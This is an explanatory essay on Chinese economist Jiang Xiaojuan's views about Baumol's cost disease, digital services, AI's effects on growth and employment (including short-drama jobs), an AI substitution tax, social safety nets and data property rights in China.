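# Jiang Xiaojuan on the digital economy and governing artificial intelligence in China

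## Who is Jiang Xiaojuan, and how does she think digital technology and AI raise growth?

Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓, born 1957) is a Chinese economist who studies industry, services and the digital economy. She earned her doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main institute for social research, and worked there as a researcher from 1989 to 2004. According to China Vitae's *Jiang Xiaojuan*, a page in a database of official careers, she was deputy director of the Research Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, from 2004 and became deputy secretary-general of the council in 2011. The World Internet Conference's *Jiang Xiaojuan* (2024) lists 14 years in government posts, which fits her leaving in 2018.

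That year she became dean of Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management. She also sat on the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was a vice-chair of its Social Construction Committee, which handles laws on matters such as social insurance. By November 2026, when the business news outlet Yicai reported on one of her speeches in *江小涓：AI带来经济增长新动能，还带来便利与平权* (2026), she was a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and director of the National Data Expert Advisory Committee.

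This record makes her an adviser with unusual access, and she knows which phrases matter to policymakers in Beijing. In September 2021 Vice-Premier Liu He said in a speech that China needed digital technology to overcome "the Baumol effect", a term few Chinese readers knew. A month later Jiang (2021) explained it to them in *What's the Baumol Effect that Vice Premier Liu He recently mentioned* (the title of an unauthorised English translation). But her speeches are not state policy, and her proposals are best read as advice that the government may or may not take. When she suggested a tax on replacing workers with AI in June 2026, Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026) presented the idea as coming from someone out of office.

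### Baumol's cost disease

Most of Jiang's writing on technology and growth starts from the effect that Liu He mentioned. The American economist William Baumol described it in 1967 using a two-sector model. Machines and large-scale production raise output per worker year after year in the "progressive" sector, mainly manufacturing, but not in the "stagnant" sector, mainly services.

Baumol's standard example is a concert. In Jiang's version, five musicians play for half an hour, which took 2.5 hours of labour in both 1790 and 1990. Over those two centuries, output per factory worker grew many times over, and factory wages grew with it. Musicians' pay had to rise too, to attract people to the profession, so concerts became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same goes for teaching, nursing and policing. This effect is known as Baumol's cost disease. Services whose productivity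 grows slowly become relatively more expensive, and they slow overall growth as their share of the economy rises.

Suppose people go on wanting services and goods in the same proportions. Each factory worker makes more every year but each musician does not, so a growing share of the workforce has to move into services to maintain those proportions. In Baumol's model, where productivity in services does not grow at all, the economy's growth rate equals manufacturing's productivity growth multiplied by the share of workers still in manufacturing. As that share shrinks towards zero, the economy's growth rate does too.

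Jiang thought this applied to China. Services overtook manufacturing there in 2012 and passed half of the economy in 2015, and in her 2021 article she listed their low productivity among the important causes of the country's slowdown. She also reported that in economies where services passed the halfway mark after the Second World War, growth rates fell at around the same time. She called this one of the rare regular patterns in economic history. The pattern is some evidence that the shift to services slows growth, but it doesn't prove it. A country usually reaches that mark when it is already fairly rich and has used up the easy gains from copying more advanced economies, so its growth would probably have slowed around then anyway.

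### Her answer: services that can travel

Jiang argues that people can now keep listening to a concert after the players stop. She developed this argument over several papers in the *Economic Research Journal* (经济研究), a leading Chinese economics journal. Her article in issue 4 of 2011 covered the real meaning, effects and trends of services growth. Her article in issue 3 of 2017, on services in a "highly connected society", added the role of networks. Its central claim is that anyone can copy online video and text without limit at almost no cost, so returns to scale exceed anything in manufacturing.

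Two years later, Jiang and Luo Libin (2019) gave the fullest statement of the evidence in *网络时代的服务全球化*, an article on the globalisation of services in the network age that revisits Baumol's reasons one by one. Traditional services are hard to make more productive because the customer has to be present while the worker works, and because the result can't be stored. Recording made it possible to store a performance, and streaming let people watch it from elsewhere. They report that about 6.3 million people attended concerts in China's concert halls in 2016, while the country had 524 million users of online music by mid-2017. One singer performed to 18,000 people in the venue and to 21 million watching live online in 166 countries, over a thousand times as many. Digital music earned about 53 billion yuan in China in 2016, three times as much as live performance, printed and recorded music, and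 copyright agency combined.

They found the same pattern outside the arts. A lecture hall holds a few hundred students, but a well-known Chinese online course drew more than 200,000 in a year. American security firms paid guards in China to watch their cameras by video link when guards' wages in the United States were at least twenty times those in China. Jiang concluded from this that a country with a very large population gains most when costs fall with scale. She said at a summit in January 2019 that China had a good chance of leading the service economy, China Daily's *Expert* (2019) reported.

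This evidence shows that the cost per listener has collapsed, which is a real answer to Baumol, but not that the services sector as a whole has become more productive. Audience numbers don't measure output per worker, and the gains go disproportionately to a few stars, as Jiang and Luo acknowledge when they describe culture and sport as winner-take-all markets. Their trade figures are weaker evidence still. They show "cultural services" rising from 2.6% of world services trade in 1980 to 9.5% in 2017, but the measure includes all charges for the use of intellectual property, which cover patent royalties and franchise fees as well as songs and films.

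In 1985, Baumol, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff considered activities that combine a fast-improving part with a stagnant one. In television, for example, transmission kept getting cheaper but making the programme did not. As the fast-improving part gets cheaper, the stagnant part comes to make up nearly all of the cost, and the whole activity ends up with the same cost problem as a string quartet. Jiang and Luo cite this paper as one of Baumol's later revisions but don't address its argument. The argument is a good objection to a theory built on streaming, but a weaker one against AI, because generative AI can cut the cost of making the first copy as well as the cost of distributing it.

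Some services may escape the cost disease. *服务业的结构和“成本病”的克服* (2012) divided Chinese services by whether firms can standardise their production, and tested Baumol's model of the disease on data from 1978 to 2010. Services that resist standardisation fitted the model, and too much growth in them brought on the disease. Services that firms can standardise did not fit it, and their growth was compatible with lasting productivity gains. Given that finding, Jiang's optimism depends on how far AI can standardise work such as teaching, diagnosis and care.

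### The claim of May 2026, in numbers

At a forum in Chengdu on 18 May 2026, Jiang extended her argument about digital technology to AI. According to a summary by Tsinghua PBCSF (2026), the university's finance school, she argued that China is at a critical stage in which the share of services is rising rapidly, that digital and intelligent technologies improve efficiency more in services than anywhere else, and that these gains will effectively offset the drag on growth. In 2021 she had warned that China faced a long decline in its growth rate without continuous help from digital technology, but by 2026 she was predicting that this help would be enough.

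The calculation below shows what the forecast requires. The growth rates are invented for illustration, and each sector is weighted by its share of value added, meaning its contribution to GDP.

| Illustrative case | Industry / services share | Industry's productivity growth | Services' productivity growth | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial economy | 60 / 40 | 5% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Service economy, services unchanged | 40 / 60 | 5% | 1% | 2.6% |
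| Service economy, services improved | 40 / 60 | 5% | 3% | 3.8% |

The shift into services lowers growth by 0.8 percentage points, but faster productivity growth in services more than offsets this. Services' productivity growth has to rise from 1% to about 2.3% to make up the loss. That is a large increase for a sector that includes hospitals, restaurants and government offices, but it is conceivable.

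The same arithmetic suggests that Jiang may overstate how much the shift to services slows growth, as well as how much digital technology can offset it. With these growth rates, each percentage point of the economy that moves into services lowers growth by only 0.04 points. Services rose from 44.3% of GDP in 2011 to 52.2% in 2018, according to Zhang Yueyou, Dong Qichang and colleagues (2020) in *人口素质红利时代的中国服务业增长*, an article on what drives China's services growth. A shift of that size would have lowered growth by about 0.3 points, while China's official growth rate fell by nearly three. Even if the gap between the two sectors' growth rates were twice as wide, most of the slowdown would have other causes.

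Not everyone agrees that the shift is rapid. Zhu Ziyang, Chen Yi and colleagues (2024), in *对外贸易、生产网络与中国产业结构转型*, treat China's move out of manufacturing as unusually slow. They explain this partly by productivity gains in manufacturing, which boost exports and so keep factories busy. Nan Yu and Yuan Fuhua (2021) compare countries in *服务业高端化与增长效率模式重塑* and find that the overall structure of China's services is roughly where that of the United States was in the mid-1920s or Japan's in the mid-1960s. If they are right, most of the drag on growth is still to come, and it is too early to tell whether AI can offset it.

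Faster growth in price-adjusted output per hour in services would suggest that the third row of the table is happening, if the price of services relative to goods also stopped rising. This would be most telling in the work that is hardest to standardise, because faster growth in streaming and online retail would only confirm what Jiang and Luo already showed. A rising share of services in GDP would not be enough, because cost disease also raises that share: when services become more expensive, they take up more of spending even if nobody receives more of them. Zhang Yueyou and colleagues list cost disease among several competing explanations for China's services boom, along with better statistics, workers and capital released from industries with too much capacity, and network technology of the kind Jiang describes.

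More recent Chinese evidence is encouraging but points to a different route. Zhang Pengyang, Ye Tian and colleagues (2024), in *服务业制造业融合与“鲍莫尔病”陷阱跨越*, used Chinese tax survey data and international input-output tables. They found that when manufacturers bought in more services, services' productivity rose relative to manufacturing's and the gap in wage costs narrowed. The effect was stronger for services sold to firms than for those sold to households, and stronger when the buyers were high-tech manufacturers. So China may be able to treat Baumol's disease through design, logistics and software for factories, where competition and scale push service firms to improve. Jiang's favourite examples, however, are songs, films and football. None of these studies isolates the effect of AI, so her statement of May 2026 remains a reasonable but untested prediction.

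### Culture, and who gets to make it

Her attention to culture has a practical background, since her 2019 article with Luo came out of a state-funded project on extending the worldwide influence of Chinese culture. Her theory also works best for culture, because cultural works cost the least to copy. Her 2021 article describes how a work gets from its creator to its audience. Phones let people watch and read anywhere, and search lets them find what they like. Online literature in China had 14 million registered authors, far more than offline publishing could present to readers. Producers use data on tastes as a guide, and recommendation algorithms match each work to likely audiences, including works by small studios that could not afford a national campaign.

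*Technology and Culture in the Digital Era* (数字时代的技术与文化), which appeared in English in 2023, turns this into a general account. Jiang examines what digital technology does for consumers, creators and producers, for social interaction and for the spread of culture. She concludes that digital content has become the mainstay of the cultural industry and that digital communication has become the main way culture spreads.

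Jiang and Luo used film to test whether production on this scale leaves everyone watching the same few things. They took worldwide box-office rankings for 7,050 films from 1989 to 2017 and measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares and equals 1 when a single producer has the whole market. The index fell from 0.93 to 0.42 when measured by country or region of production. Without ticket sales in mainland China, the 2017 figure was 0.57, and they concluded that the growth of the Chinese market had made world cinema more diverse.

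The result is less solid than it looks. The 1989 ranking contains only American and British films, though India, Japan, France and Hong Kong all had busy film industries then, so part of the fall must come from better coverage. The index also measures the world total, not what any one audience sees. *Wolf Warrior 2*, the most successful Chinese film in the data, made 98% of its money in mainland China. When audiences in a large national market watch domestic films, the index falls even if no viewer anywhere has seen anything new.

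By 2026 she had shifted her emphasis from audiences to creators. In her speech at the Hongqiao International Economic Forum in Shanghai on 6 November 2026, which Yicai reported, she argued that AI gives huge numbers of ordinary people access to kinds of consumption and creation that only people with high incomes or a good education used to enjoy. She calls this the good of equal access (平权之善) and wants it respected as much as AI's contribution to growth, whatever effect the same tools have on jobs in film and short drama. The argument builds on one she made in 2021, when she complained that Soviet accounting, which recognised only physical products as wealth, still influenced Chinese thinking. She defended what she called "happiness consumption" as demand no less real than the demand for cars.

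### Spending, and the benefits that GDP misses

In the Hongqiao speech, Jiang also made a more conventional argument about spending. She said digitisation "finds you", in that a shop tags its customers and shows them things they are known to want. AI "understands you" by using text, images and speech to pick up wants that customers have not expressed, and it stirs new ones. On the supply side, AI lets firms design, make and deliver small batches quickly and cheaply, so they can meet short-lived demand.

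This could well raise sales for the firms that do it. It may not raise total consumption, because a household that buys one tempting thing may skip another. Total consumption goes up only if people earn more or save less. Better matching makes a given amount of spending more satisfying, and that may be the larger effect for now. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published a report on AI and consumption, *“人工智能+消费”发展研究报告*. In the first of the report's three stages, AI is a tool for making search and recommendation more efficient.

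Jiang counts more satisfaction from the same spending as a "benefit of convenience" (便利之益), which GDP does not record. Her examples are people booking their own tickets instead of going to an agent, and reading free online news instead of subscribing to a newspaper. This gain is consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its user and what the user pays. A reader who paid 20 yuan a month for a newspaper worth 25 to her had a surplus of 5 yuan. If she now reads free news worth 30 to her, her surplus is 30 yuan, while GDP, leaving advertising aside, has fallen by 20. Most of her gain is money that the publisher no longer receives, so society gains less than 25 yuan, but more than GDP shows.

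This is in tension with the forecast of May 2026. If AI makes services productive and firms sell the extra output, the gain appears in GDP and supports the growth rate, as in the third row of the table. If the gain reaches people as free services, it does not appear in GDP, and it may replace paid work that GDP used to count. Both can happen at once in different industries, but the same yuan of benefit cannot be both sold and free. A government that relies on AI to sustain measured growth and the tax revenue that comes with it needs to know how the benefits divide, which Jiang has not estimated.

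In a speech in Chongqing in March 2026, which a blogger summarised in English under the title *AI for Good*, she proposed measuring the uncounted part with surveys of willingness to pay, also known as contingent valuation. Researchers ask a sample of users how much they would pay to keep a free service, or how much someone would have to pay them to give it up for a month. If ten million users value the service at an average of 30 yuan a month, it yields 3.6 billion yuan of surplus a year.

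The method is poorly suited to Jiang's claim that people with low incomes or little schooling gain the most in proportion, for instance because video serves those who read with difficulty. Poor users cannot offer much money for a service, however much it matters to them, so a total in yuan will understate the gains Jiang most wants to count. Asking how much money people would accept to give up the service helps somewhat, since the answer does not depend on what they can afford, and so does reporting the answers as a share of income.

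The other difficulty is that people will pay to keep things that harm them. In the Chongqing speech, Jiang said that games designed to be addictive and filter bubbles (feeds that show people only more of what they already like) cause lasting psychological damage. In 2021, by contrast, she worried about unhealthy content such as rumours and the flaunting of wealth, but listed algorithmic matching only as a gain. In a survey, a compulsive user will name a high price for the app that keeps him awake, and the researcher will record that price as surplus even though it reflects his compulsion. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking the same people again after some weeks without the service. If they then value it much less, part of the first figure was habit.

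Jiang would hold producers responsible for such harm much as manufacturers are held responsible for defective goods, with government and society regulating alongside the producers. The comparison is hard to apply because an inspector can find a fault in a kettle by examining it, while a feed that harms one teenager may not harm his sister, and the harm may take years to show.

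## What does she expect AI to do to jobs, and what does she want the state to do about it?

Jiang's growth forecast depends on services producing more per worker, and one way an office can do that is to employ fewer people. She briefly discussed AI's effect on jobs in *分布式AI治理* (October 2025), a paper mostly about who should govern the technology. She wrote that earlier technological revolutions had created more jobs than they destroyed, but that it was hard to believe this would happen again. In her view, generative AI might replace many kinds of skilled work, and the new wealth might then go to the owners of capital and technology without reaching workers.

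In June 2026 she gave two reasons for thinking that AI affects jobs differently from earlier technologies. In a speech at the Caixin Summer Summit, which Trivium China's *Policy advisors advocate for taxing AI* (2026) dates to 17 June, she said that earlier technologies assisted people, while AI can act on its own, so its effect on jobs has no precedent. Her second reason, given at a forum held by a Tsinghua research institute, was that people who lose jobs to AI have more trouble moving into new ones. When China's textile industry shrank and advanced manufacturing grew, many textile workers could find similar work elsewhere. A mill's bookkeeper, for example, could keep the books of a machine-tool maker. AI shrinks the same occupation in every industry at once, and the new jobs need different skills. Caixin's report of the forum, *江小涓：AI时代新旧岗位再就业接口不畅，应加大救济力度* (2026), quotes her as saying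 that the "interface" between old and new jobs no longer works.

The second reason is more useful because it explains how unemployment could rise even if the total number of jobs didn't fall. Word processors also removed typists from every industry, so this isn't entirely new, but it would be new for many occupations to disappear across industries within a few years. Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026) support the first reason with theory in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*. They add AI's ability to teach itself to a standard model in which machines take over some tasks while new tasks bring work back to people. This worsens the outlook for jobs and income inequality in the model, but doesn't establish how large the actual effect will be.

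Jiang sounded calmer at the Bund Summit, a finance conference held in Shanghai from 19 to 22 October 2026. She said AI's shock to jobs was not yet very serious. According to *江小涓谈AI对就业的影响* (2026), a report of her remarks, she thought that AI mainly affected repetitive and predictable office work, that junior white-collar jobs bore most of the impact, and that there had been no large-scale direct layoffs. She expected the effects to keep building over the long run.

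Other economists saw much the same. Zhang Dandan, a labour economist at Peking University, told Caixin in June that employers were holding back on new entry-level posts more than they were dismissing staff (*AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs*, 2026). Cai Fang, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one of China's leading labour economists, said at the same summit as Jiang that AI's shock to employment was visible in some recruitment data but not yet in national figures (Yicai, *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期*, 2026).

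Jiang's statements mostly fit together as a mild short-run claim and a severe long-run one, though two of them fit less well. In June she said that layoffs were now happening in every kind of post, which is hard to reconcile with what she said four months later. And the example she chose in October was an industry in which, by her account, AI had created more jobs than it destroyed. One industry can gain jobs while the whole economy loses them, so this doesn't contradict her doubts of 2025, but it does lend support to the optimism she had rejected.

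### Film and short dramas

Jiang said that in film and television, AI had replaced much of the work of making films and long series, and employment had fallen from 1.3 million to 700,000. But more than a million people had found work in short dramas, which are serials made for phones in episodes of a minute or two. That makes a net gain of at least 400,000 jobs. She added that ordinary young people benefited too, since they could earn something from audiences of only a few thousand.

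The report of her remarks gives no source for these numbers, so they should be treated with caution. Similar numbers appear in a Peking University study, *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (2026), by Zhang Dandan, Jiang Shaoxiang and colleagues. They estimated that short dramas employed 690,000 people directly in 2025 and supported another 1.34 million jobs indirectly, in areas such as catering and equipment hire. Rounded, these match the figures Jiang Xiaojuan gave for jobs in film and long series, 700,000 after AI and 1.3 million before it. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, then Jiang Xiaojuan or the reporter presented direct and indirect jobs in short dramas as jobs in film and long series after and before AI, and the figures are not evidence that 600,000 jobs were lost.

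The Peking University estimates are also uncertain. No official statistics cover employment in short dramas, so the team combined fieldwork and interviews with a model. It estimated that there were 450,000 people in production teams, 32,000 main actors and 207,000 extras. For indirect jobs, it assumed that each direct job supports 1.95 others.

Their count of working days is more informative than the headcount. Direct work on short dramas came to about 36.85 million days in 2025, or roughly 53 days for each of the 690,000 people. At 250 days a year, that is about 147,000 full-time jobs. Extras earned 80 to 150 yuan a day, so an extra who worked 53 days at the top rate would have made about 8,000 yuan that year. Film and long series also hire by the project, so a fair comparison with the jobs lost there would need to measure both in working days.

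Some of the same people found work again. Zhang Dandan and colleagues describe many directors, producers and cinematographers moving to short dramas as the market for long series shrank. Short dramas have crews of 60 to 90 people instead of 200 or more, and shoots usually last five to ten days. Newcomers also shared the work, since about half of the actors had no formal training.

AI can't have caused most of this boom. The short-drama market grew from under 1 billion yuan in 2020 to about 100 billion in 2025, and its fastest growth began in 2022, before AI could make watchable video. The study attributes the growth to phones, recommendation algorithms and viewers who have only short stretches of free time. The same change in viewing habits probably explains part of the decline in long series.

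When AI came into wide use in short dramas, it replaced people who worked on them. Du Hengfeng, a commentator at National Business Daily, described the result in *没有真人的AI剧引爆资本市场* (2026). Of the 128,000 short dramas released in the first quarter of 2026, 95% were AI-generated, at a quarter of the cost of live action or less. Producers saved on camera crews, lighting, costumes, locations and extras. A trained actor who had worked on more than ten short dramas was offered a leading role at 200 yuan a day. Hengdian, the studio town in Zhejiang where over 100,000 actors are registered, was quiet after the spring holiday. If Jiang's million jobs are the ones in live-action short drama, AI did little to create them and now threatens most of them.

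*在AI微短剧里，他们找到了就业新赛道* (2026), a People's Daily report, gives a more positive account from Zhengzhou, another centre of the industry. A former live-action director now generates AI images and picks out the usable ones. Another left a crew of more than thirty people to make AI dramas alone, as a "one-person company" that gets its scripts, computing power and orders from a larger firm. Advertised demand for AI video editors rose by 179% in a year. The head of the larger firm says AI dramas create far more jobs than they destroy, but his own example makes this doubtful. Output has grown about fourteenfold, from a little over 3,000 titles a month in the Peking University study to nearly 43,000 in early 2026, if the two counts are comparable. If one person can do the work of thirty, that much output would still need fewer than half as many people as before.

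The evidence fits the claim about small audiences least well. AI has let far more people make dramas, as Jiang says it would, but few of them can make a living from it. According to CCTV Finance's *缺人！年薪近百万元，AI短剧爆发* (2026), an AI short drama generally needs more than 40 million plays to make a profit, and fewer than 1% reach that number. Within half a year, the rate for standard AI dramas fell from 5,000 yuan a minute to a few hundred, which is close to cost. Makers of dramas commissioned by brands still get 10,000 to 20,000 yuan a minute, and people who know both AI and film-making can earn nearly a million yuan a year. Du cites media reports that about 70% of turnover is spent on buying viewers' attention, and says the platforms, which control that attention, earn the most.

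### Safety nets, and who pays for them

Jiang's main advice to the state in June was to build up social safety nets before putting more money directly into AI. She wants more generous relief for people who lose their jobs and proper cover for China's roughly 200 million flexible workers, meaning couriers, freelancers, day labourers and others without a regular employer. By October she said the government was already working on both.

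Flexible workers need separate treatment because, as Cai points out, China built its social insurance around the employer. An actor who works 53 days a year for a dozen producers fits that system badly, as does a graduate whom nobody hires. Unemployment insurance pays people who have already contributed through a job, so it does little for those who can't find a first one, and they may be the largest group that AI has hurt so far. Jiang's own diagnosis of October therefore implies a need for help that doesn't depend on having been laid off.

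She also wants to change the tax system. In October she said that firms get relief from value-added tax (VAT) when they buy equipment but have no stable reward for taking on workers. A firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it has paid to suppliers, and hands over the rest. The table compares a firm that spends a million yuan on a machine with one that spends a million on wages. It uses China's standard 13% VAT rate on goods and the usual 16% employer's pension contribution, and leaves out smaller contributions.

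| Yuan | Machine | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Price before VAT, or wages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| VAT paid to the seller | 130,000 | 0 |
| VAT credited or refunded | −130,000 | 0 |
| Employer's pension contribution | 0 | 160,000 |
| Net cost to the firm | 1,000,000 | 1,160,000 |

Jiang is right that the system favours machines over workers, but the reason is social insurance, not ordinary VAT relief. Social insurance makes workers more expensive to employ. It isn't purely a tax, because workers get a pension in return, but the firm still has to pay it. VAT relief, at any rate of VAT, only gives back tax that the firm has paid to the machine's seller, and wages carry no VAT to give back. Only deductions beyond the tax actually paid would subsidise equipment.

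The obvious remedy is to cut those contributions, but they finance the safety net that Jiang wants to strengthen. If the state takes less from payrolls, it has to find the money elsewhere, so she calls for a better balance between taxes on capital and taxes on labour.

### The AI substitution tax

One possible source of money is an AI substitution tax, or a compensation fee with the same purpose, which Jiang raised in June 2026. Others in China had already discussed a similar idea. In September 2025 Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at a think tank under the state planning agency, said scholars had suggested a "robot tax" to pass some of companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers, according to Bloomberg's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025).

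In her October 2025 paper, Jiang had already made a moral case for sharing the gains from AI. She argued that AI rests on knowledge the whole of society has built up over time, and that the vast amount of data behind it is enough to show this. She concluded that society deserves a share of what AI earns. A footnote mentions universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen, as a much-discussed idea, but she doesn't endorse it.

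The data argument is a reasonable case for sharing the gains from AI, though it applies to the steam engine too, and people who supplied data often got free services in exchange. It is a poor argument for a tax on substitution. Everybody contributed to the data, so people whose jobs are safe would also have a claim. And the companies that profited from the data are mainly AI developers, whereas the tax would fall on a bank or an insurer that uses AI to replace its clerks. The argument better supports taxing AI profits to pay for universal benefits. A substitution tax needs a different justification, which is that a firm that saves money by dismissing people leaves others to bear part of the cost.

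The fee would also be hard to administer, because someone has to decide what counts as substitution. If it were 50,000 yuan for each post that AI replaces, a bank that installed AI and dismissed 100 clerks would owe 5 million. If the bank instead stopped hiring and let the 100 leave over three years, it might owe nothing, and most of the adjustment seems to be happening this way. A new online bank that never had clerks would owe nothing either, though it might take the first bank's customers. The one-person drama company that does the work of a crew of thirty would also owe nothing. The fee would fall hardest on established employers that openly replace workers with AI.

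Special taxes on AI could also reduce investment, which is partly why the International Monetary Fund advised against them in *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024). Lower investment would make Jiang's own forecast less likely to come true, because it relies on service firms adopting AI quickly. The IMF does agree with the other half of her programme, and recommends more generous unemployment insurance that covers more people and moves with them between jobs.

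Jiang came closest to replying in October, when she called the replacement of people by machines and AI a natural trend and asked for tax rules that favour firms which keep or add jobs. Rewarding firms for employing people, like taxing them for replacing people, makes workers cheaper relative to machines. The reward is easier to administer, because the tax office can count employees without knowing why any of them left. But it costs the state money, whereas the tax would raise it, and firms would collect the reward for many people they were going to employ anyway. Du's proposal avoids both problems. He would end preferential tax rates for platforms and technology companies that profit hugely from AI, and spend the proceeds on employment. The state already knows which companies get those rates. This looks like a better first step than a substitution tax.

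### Cai Fang's alternative

Cai starts from a similar diagnosis but puts universal benefits first. In a 19 June 2026 article for Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's central training school, he called for lifelong training funded mainly by the government, minimum wages that move towards living wages, and a basic pension for all older people, whether or not they have contributed. Pekingnology published the text in English as *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*. Like Jiang, he mentions universal basic income, but he makes more use of it, treating it as a guide for extending China's existing minimum income support.

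Cai favors universal benefits because AI makes it ever harder to say who needs help and why. This is also an argument against Jiang's tax, since if officials can't tell which workers lost their jobs to AI, they can't tell which firms replaced them. He and Jiang agree on incentives. Cai observes that replacing workers benefits a firm at once, while the benefits of creating jobs come later and go largely to society, and he wants public policy to bring some of those benefits forward.

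They differ over funding. In *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025), Cai argued that the state should raise social spending as a share of GDP, distribute first, and let the higher productivity that AI brings cover the cost over a generation. This avoids a new tax on firms but leaves a budget shortfall if productivity rises slowly. At the Bund Summit, he said that productivity may follow a J-curve, dipping or stalling before it climbs, and that firms may already be shedding workers during the dip. A substitution tax would raise money in those years, though from firms that had not yet gained much.

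Cai also said that industrial policy should nurture industries with low productivity but much room for demand to grow, especially services, and that jobs and pay there should depend somewhat less on what each worker produces. This is in tension with Jiang's hopes for growth. In Baumol's model, workers no longer needed in factories move into services, where productivity grows slowly. If AI cures this cost disease, services may stop absorbing those workers, unless people buy so many more services that employment holds up.

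### The State Council's opinion of October 2026

On 23 October 2026, the day after the Bund Summit ended, the government published an opinion on AI and employment from the State Council's General Office. In China, an opinion is a policy document that guides ministries and local governments. According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), it sets out 18 tasks in six areas. Several of its aims match Jiang's and Cai's, including social insurance for flexible workers and a distribution of income adapted to AI, but the timing is not evidence that either of them shaped it. Xinhua's Chinese summary does not list an AI tax among the tasks.

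Jiang would change the cost of replacing a worker, while the opinion is meant to manage where and how fast firms replace workers. It directs officials to promote AI first in dangerous jobs and those short of labour, and to be careful about its scope and pace in labour-intensive industries. When officials review AI projects in fields where firms need approval to enter the market, they must also assess the risk to employment if the project could eliminate many jobs. In other fields, they are to do so as circumstances allow. The opinion also encourages firms to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work.

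This buffer could help with the problem Jiang described in June, since a bookkeeper with six months' notice has time to retrain. But firms are only encouraged to offer it, and the opinion doesn't specify how long it should be. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised closer monitoring of job losses and a basic safety net for everyone, Yicai reported in *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (2026). The safety net matters more than the buffer for the people AI has affected most so far, because a graduate who was never hired, or an extra between productions, has no employer to give them notice.

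## How should the state handle data, online platforms and its own new powers?

Jiang argues on moral grounds that the gains from AI should be shared because the whole of society supplied the data. This raises the question of what kind of property data is. Since March 2020 Chinese policy has counted data as a factor of production, an input alongside land, labour, capital and technology. But data behaves very differently from land, labour or machines, and the state is still working out who may use it, who may sell it and who gets the money.

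### Why data is hard to own and to price

Unlike a bale of cotton, a set of hospital scans can be used by two companies at once, for instance to train models. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission told Pan Jie (2022), a Xinhua reporter, that use doesn't exhaust data and that copying it costs almost nothing, which makes the usual rules on property and trade hard to apply. Li Sanxi, Li Jiaqi and Liu Xiaolu (2023), in *数据要素市场高质量发展的内涵特征与推进路径*, add that data becomes more valuable when combined with other data, that using it produces more data, and that sharing it can compromise other people's privacy.

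Combining datasets makes it hard to set a fair price. Suppose a drug company would pay 1 million yuan for a hospital's scans, and 1 million for an insurer's records of what later happened to the same patients. The two datasets together might be worth 10 million, because the company could learn which scans predict illness. Neither holder can say how much of that value comes from its data. Any split of the 10 million that gives each more than 1 million is better for both than selling alone.

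The buyer also can't judge data without seeing it, and once he has seen it he has less reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962. Technology solves part of the problem. Companies in Chinese civil aviation run joint calculations without sharing their raw records, according to *数据要素赋能智慧商业 重塑产业新生态*, a report by People's Daily Online (2026). This protects the seller, but the buyer still has to take the quality of the records partly on trust.

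### The Data 20 Articles

In December 2022 the party's Central Committee and the State Council published a policy document that Chinese officials call the Data 20 Articles. It covers property rights, trading, the distribution of income and security, but avoids the question of who owns data (Hunan Daily, 2022). Zhang Jihong, who worked on Shanghai's 2021 data law, illustrated the difficulty at a panel with the example of a diner who photographs a dish and posts a review on a ratings site. It is unclear whether the review belongs to the diner or to the site (Wenhui Daily, 2023).

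The Data 20 Articles leave open who owns data and separate three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made from it. A restaurant ratings site might hold reviews and license an analyst to process them, and the analyst might then sell restaurants a report on local tastes, without anyone needing to own the reviews outright.

Chinese lawyers disagree about whether these should be strong rights. Zhang Xinbao (2023), in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置*, treats them as a new kind of property, enforceable against everyone, like rights in land or patents. Zhou Hanhua (2023), in *数据确权的误区*, thinks assigning such rights is a mistake. He would protect data only through liability, so people could use it without permission in advance but would have to pay for any damage caused by misuse. He fears an "anticommons", in which so many people hold a veto that nobody can use the resource. If five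 holders of the medical records above each demanded 3 million yuan for a combination worth 10 million, the drug company would not buy, although a deal could have benefited all six.

Zhou's argument is strong for data that is useful only in combination, which includes much of what AI developers want. It is weaker for a costly dataset that a firm would never have built if competitors could take it and argue about damages later. In mid-2026 the National Data Administration, the government's data agency, issued trial guidelines on registering data property rights, Beijing News reported in *国家数据局：探索“数据换数据、换订单、换服务”等流通利用模式* (2026). Their effects will show which problem is more common. A register could make deals easier by identifying whom buyers need to ask, but it could also encourage everyone listed to ask for payment.

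Jiang published an article on data and innovation in 2024, *数据、数据关系与数字时代的创新范式*. Her case for giving society a share of AI's earnings concerns income more than ownership. Zhang Xinbao would instead give the property interest in personal data to the firm that did the work of processing it, while the individual keeps privacy rights. In *数据供给、流通与应用逻辑* (2025), Duan Litao and Li Haijian suggest exploring ways to pay individuals part of the income. Jiang's approach has a practical advantage, since a tax on profits doesn't require anyone to work out how much each user's review earned.

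### Selling data, swapping it and giving it away

The Data 20 Articles provide for trade both on official exchanges and directly between firms. Li (2024), in *Effective market key to data element ecosystem*, describes inactive trading on the exchanges, high compliance costs for sellers and an incomplete pricing system. Hou Liyang and Shi Wenyu (2026), in *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构*, worry that an exchange which both competes for business and supervises its own traders may extend its authority to deals made elsewhere. A stock exchange can find one price for a company's shares because they are the same whoever buys them, but a set of hospital scans is worth a great deal to one buyer and nothing to most others, so private negotiation suits it better. Duan and Li accordingly favour direct connections between firms' computer systems for company data.

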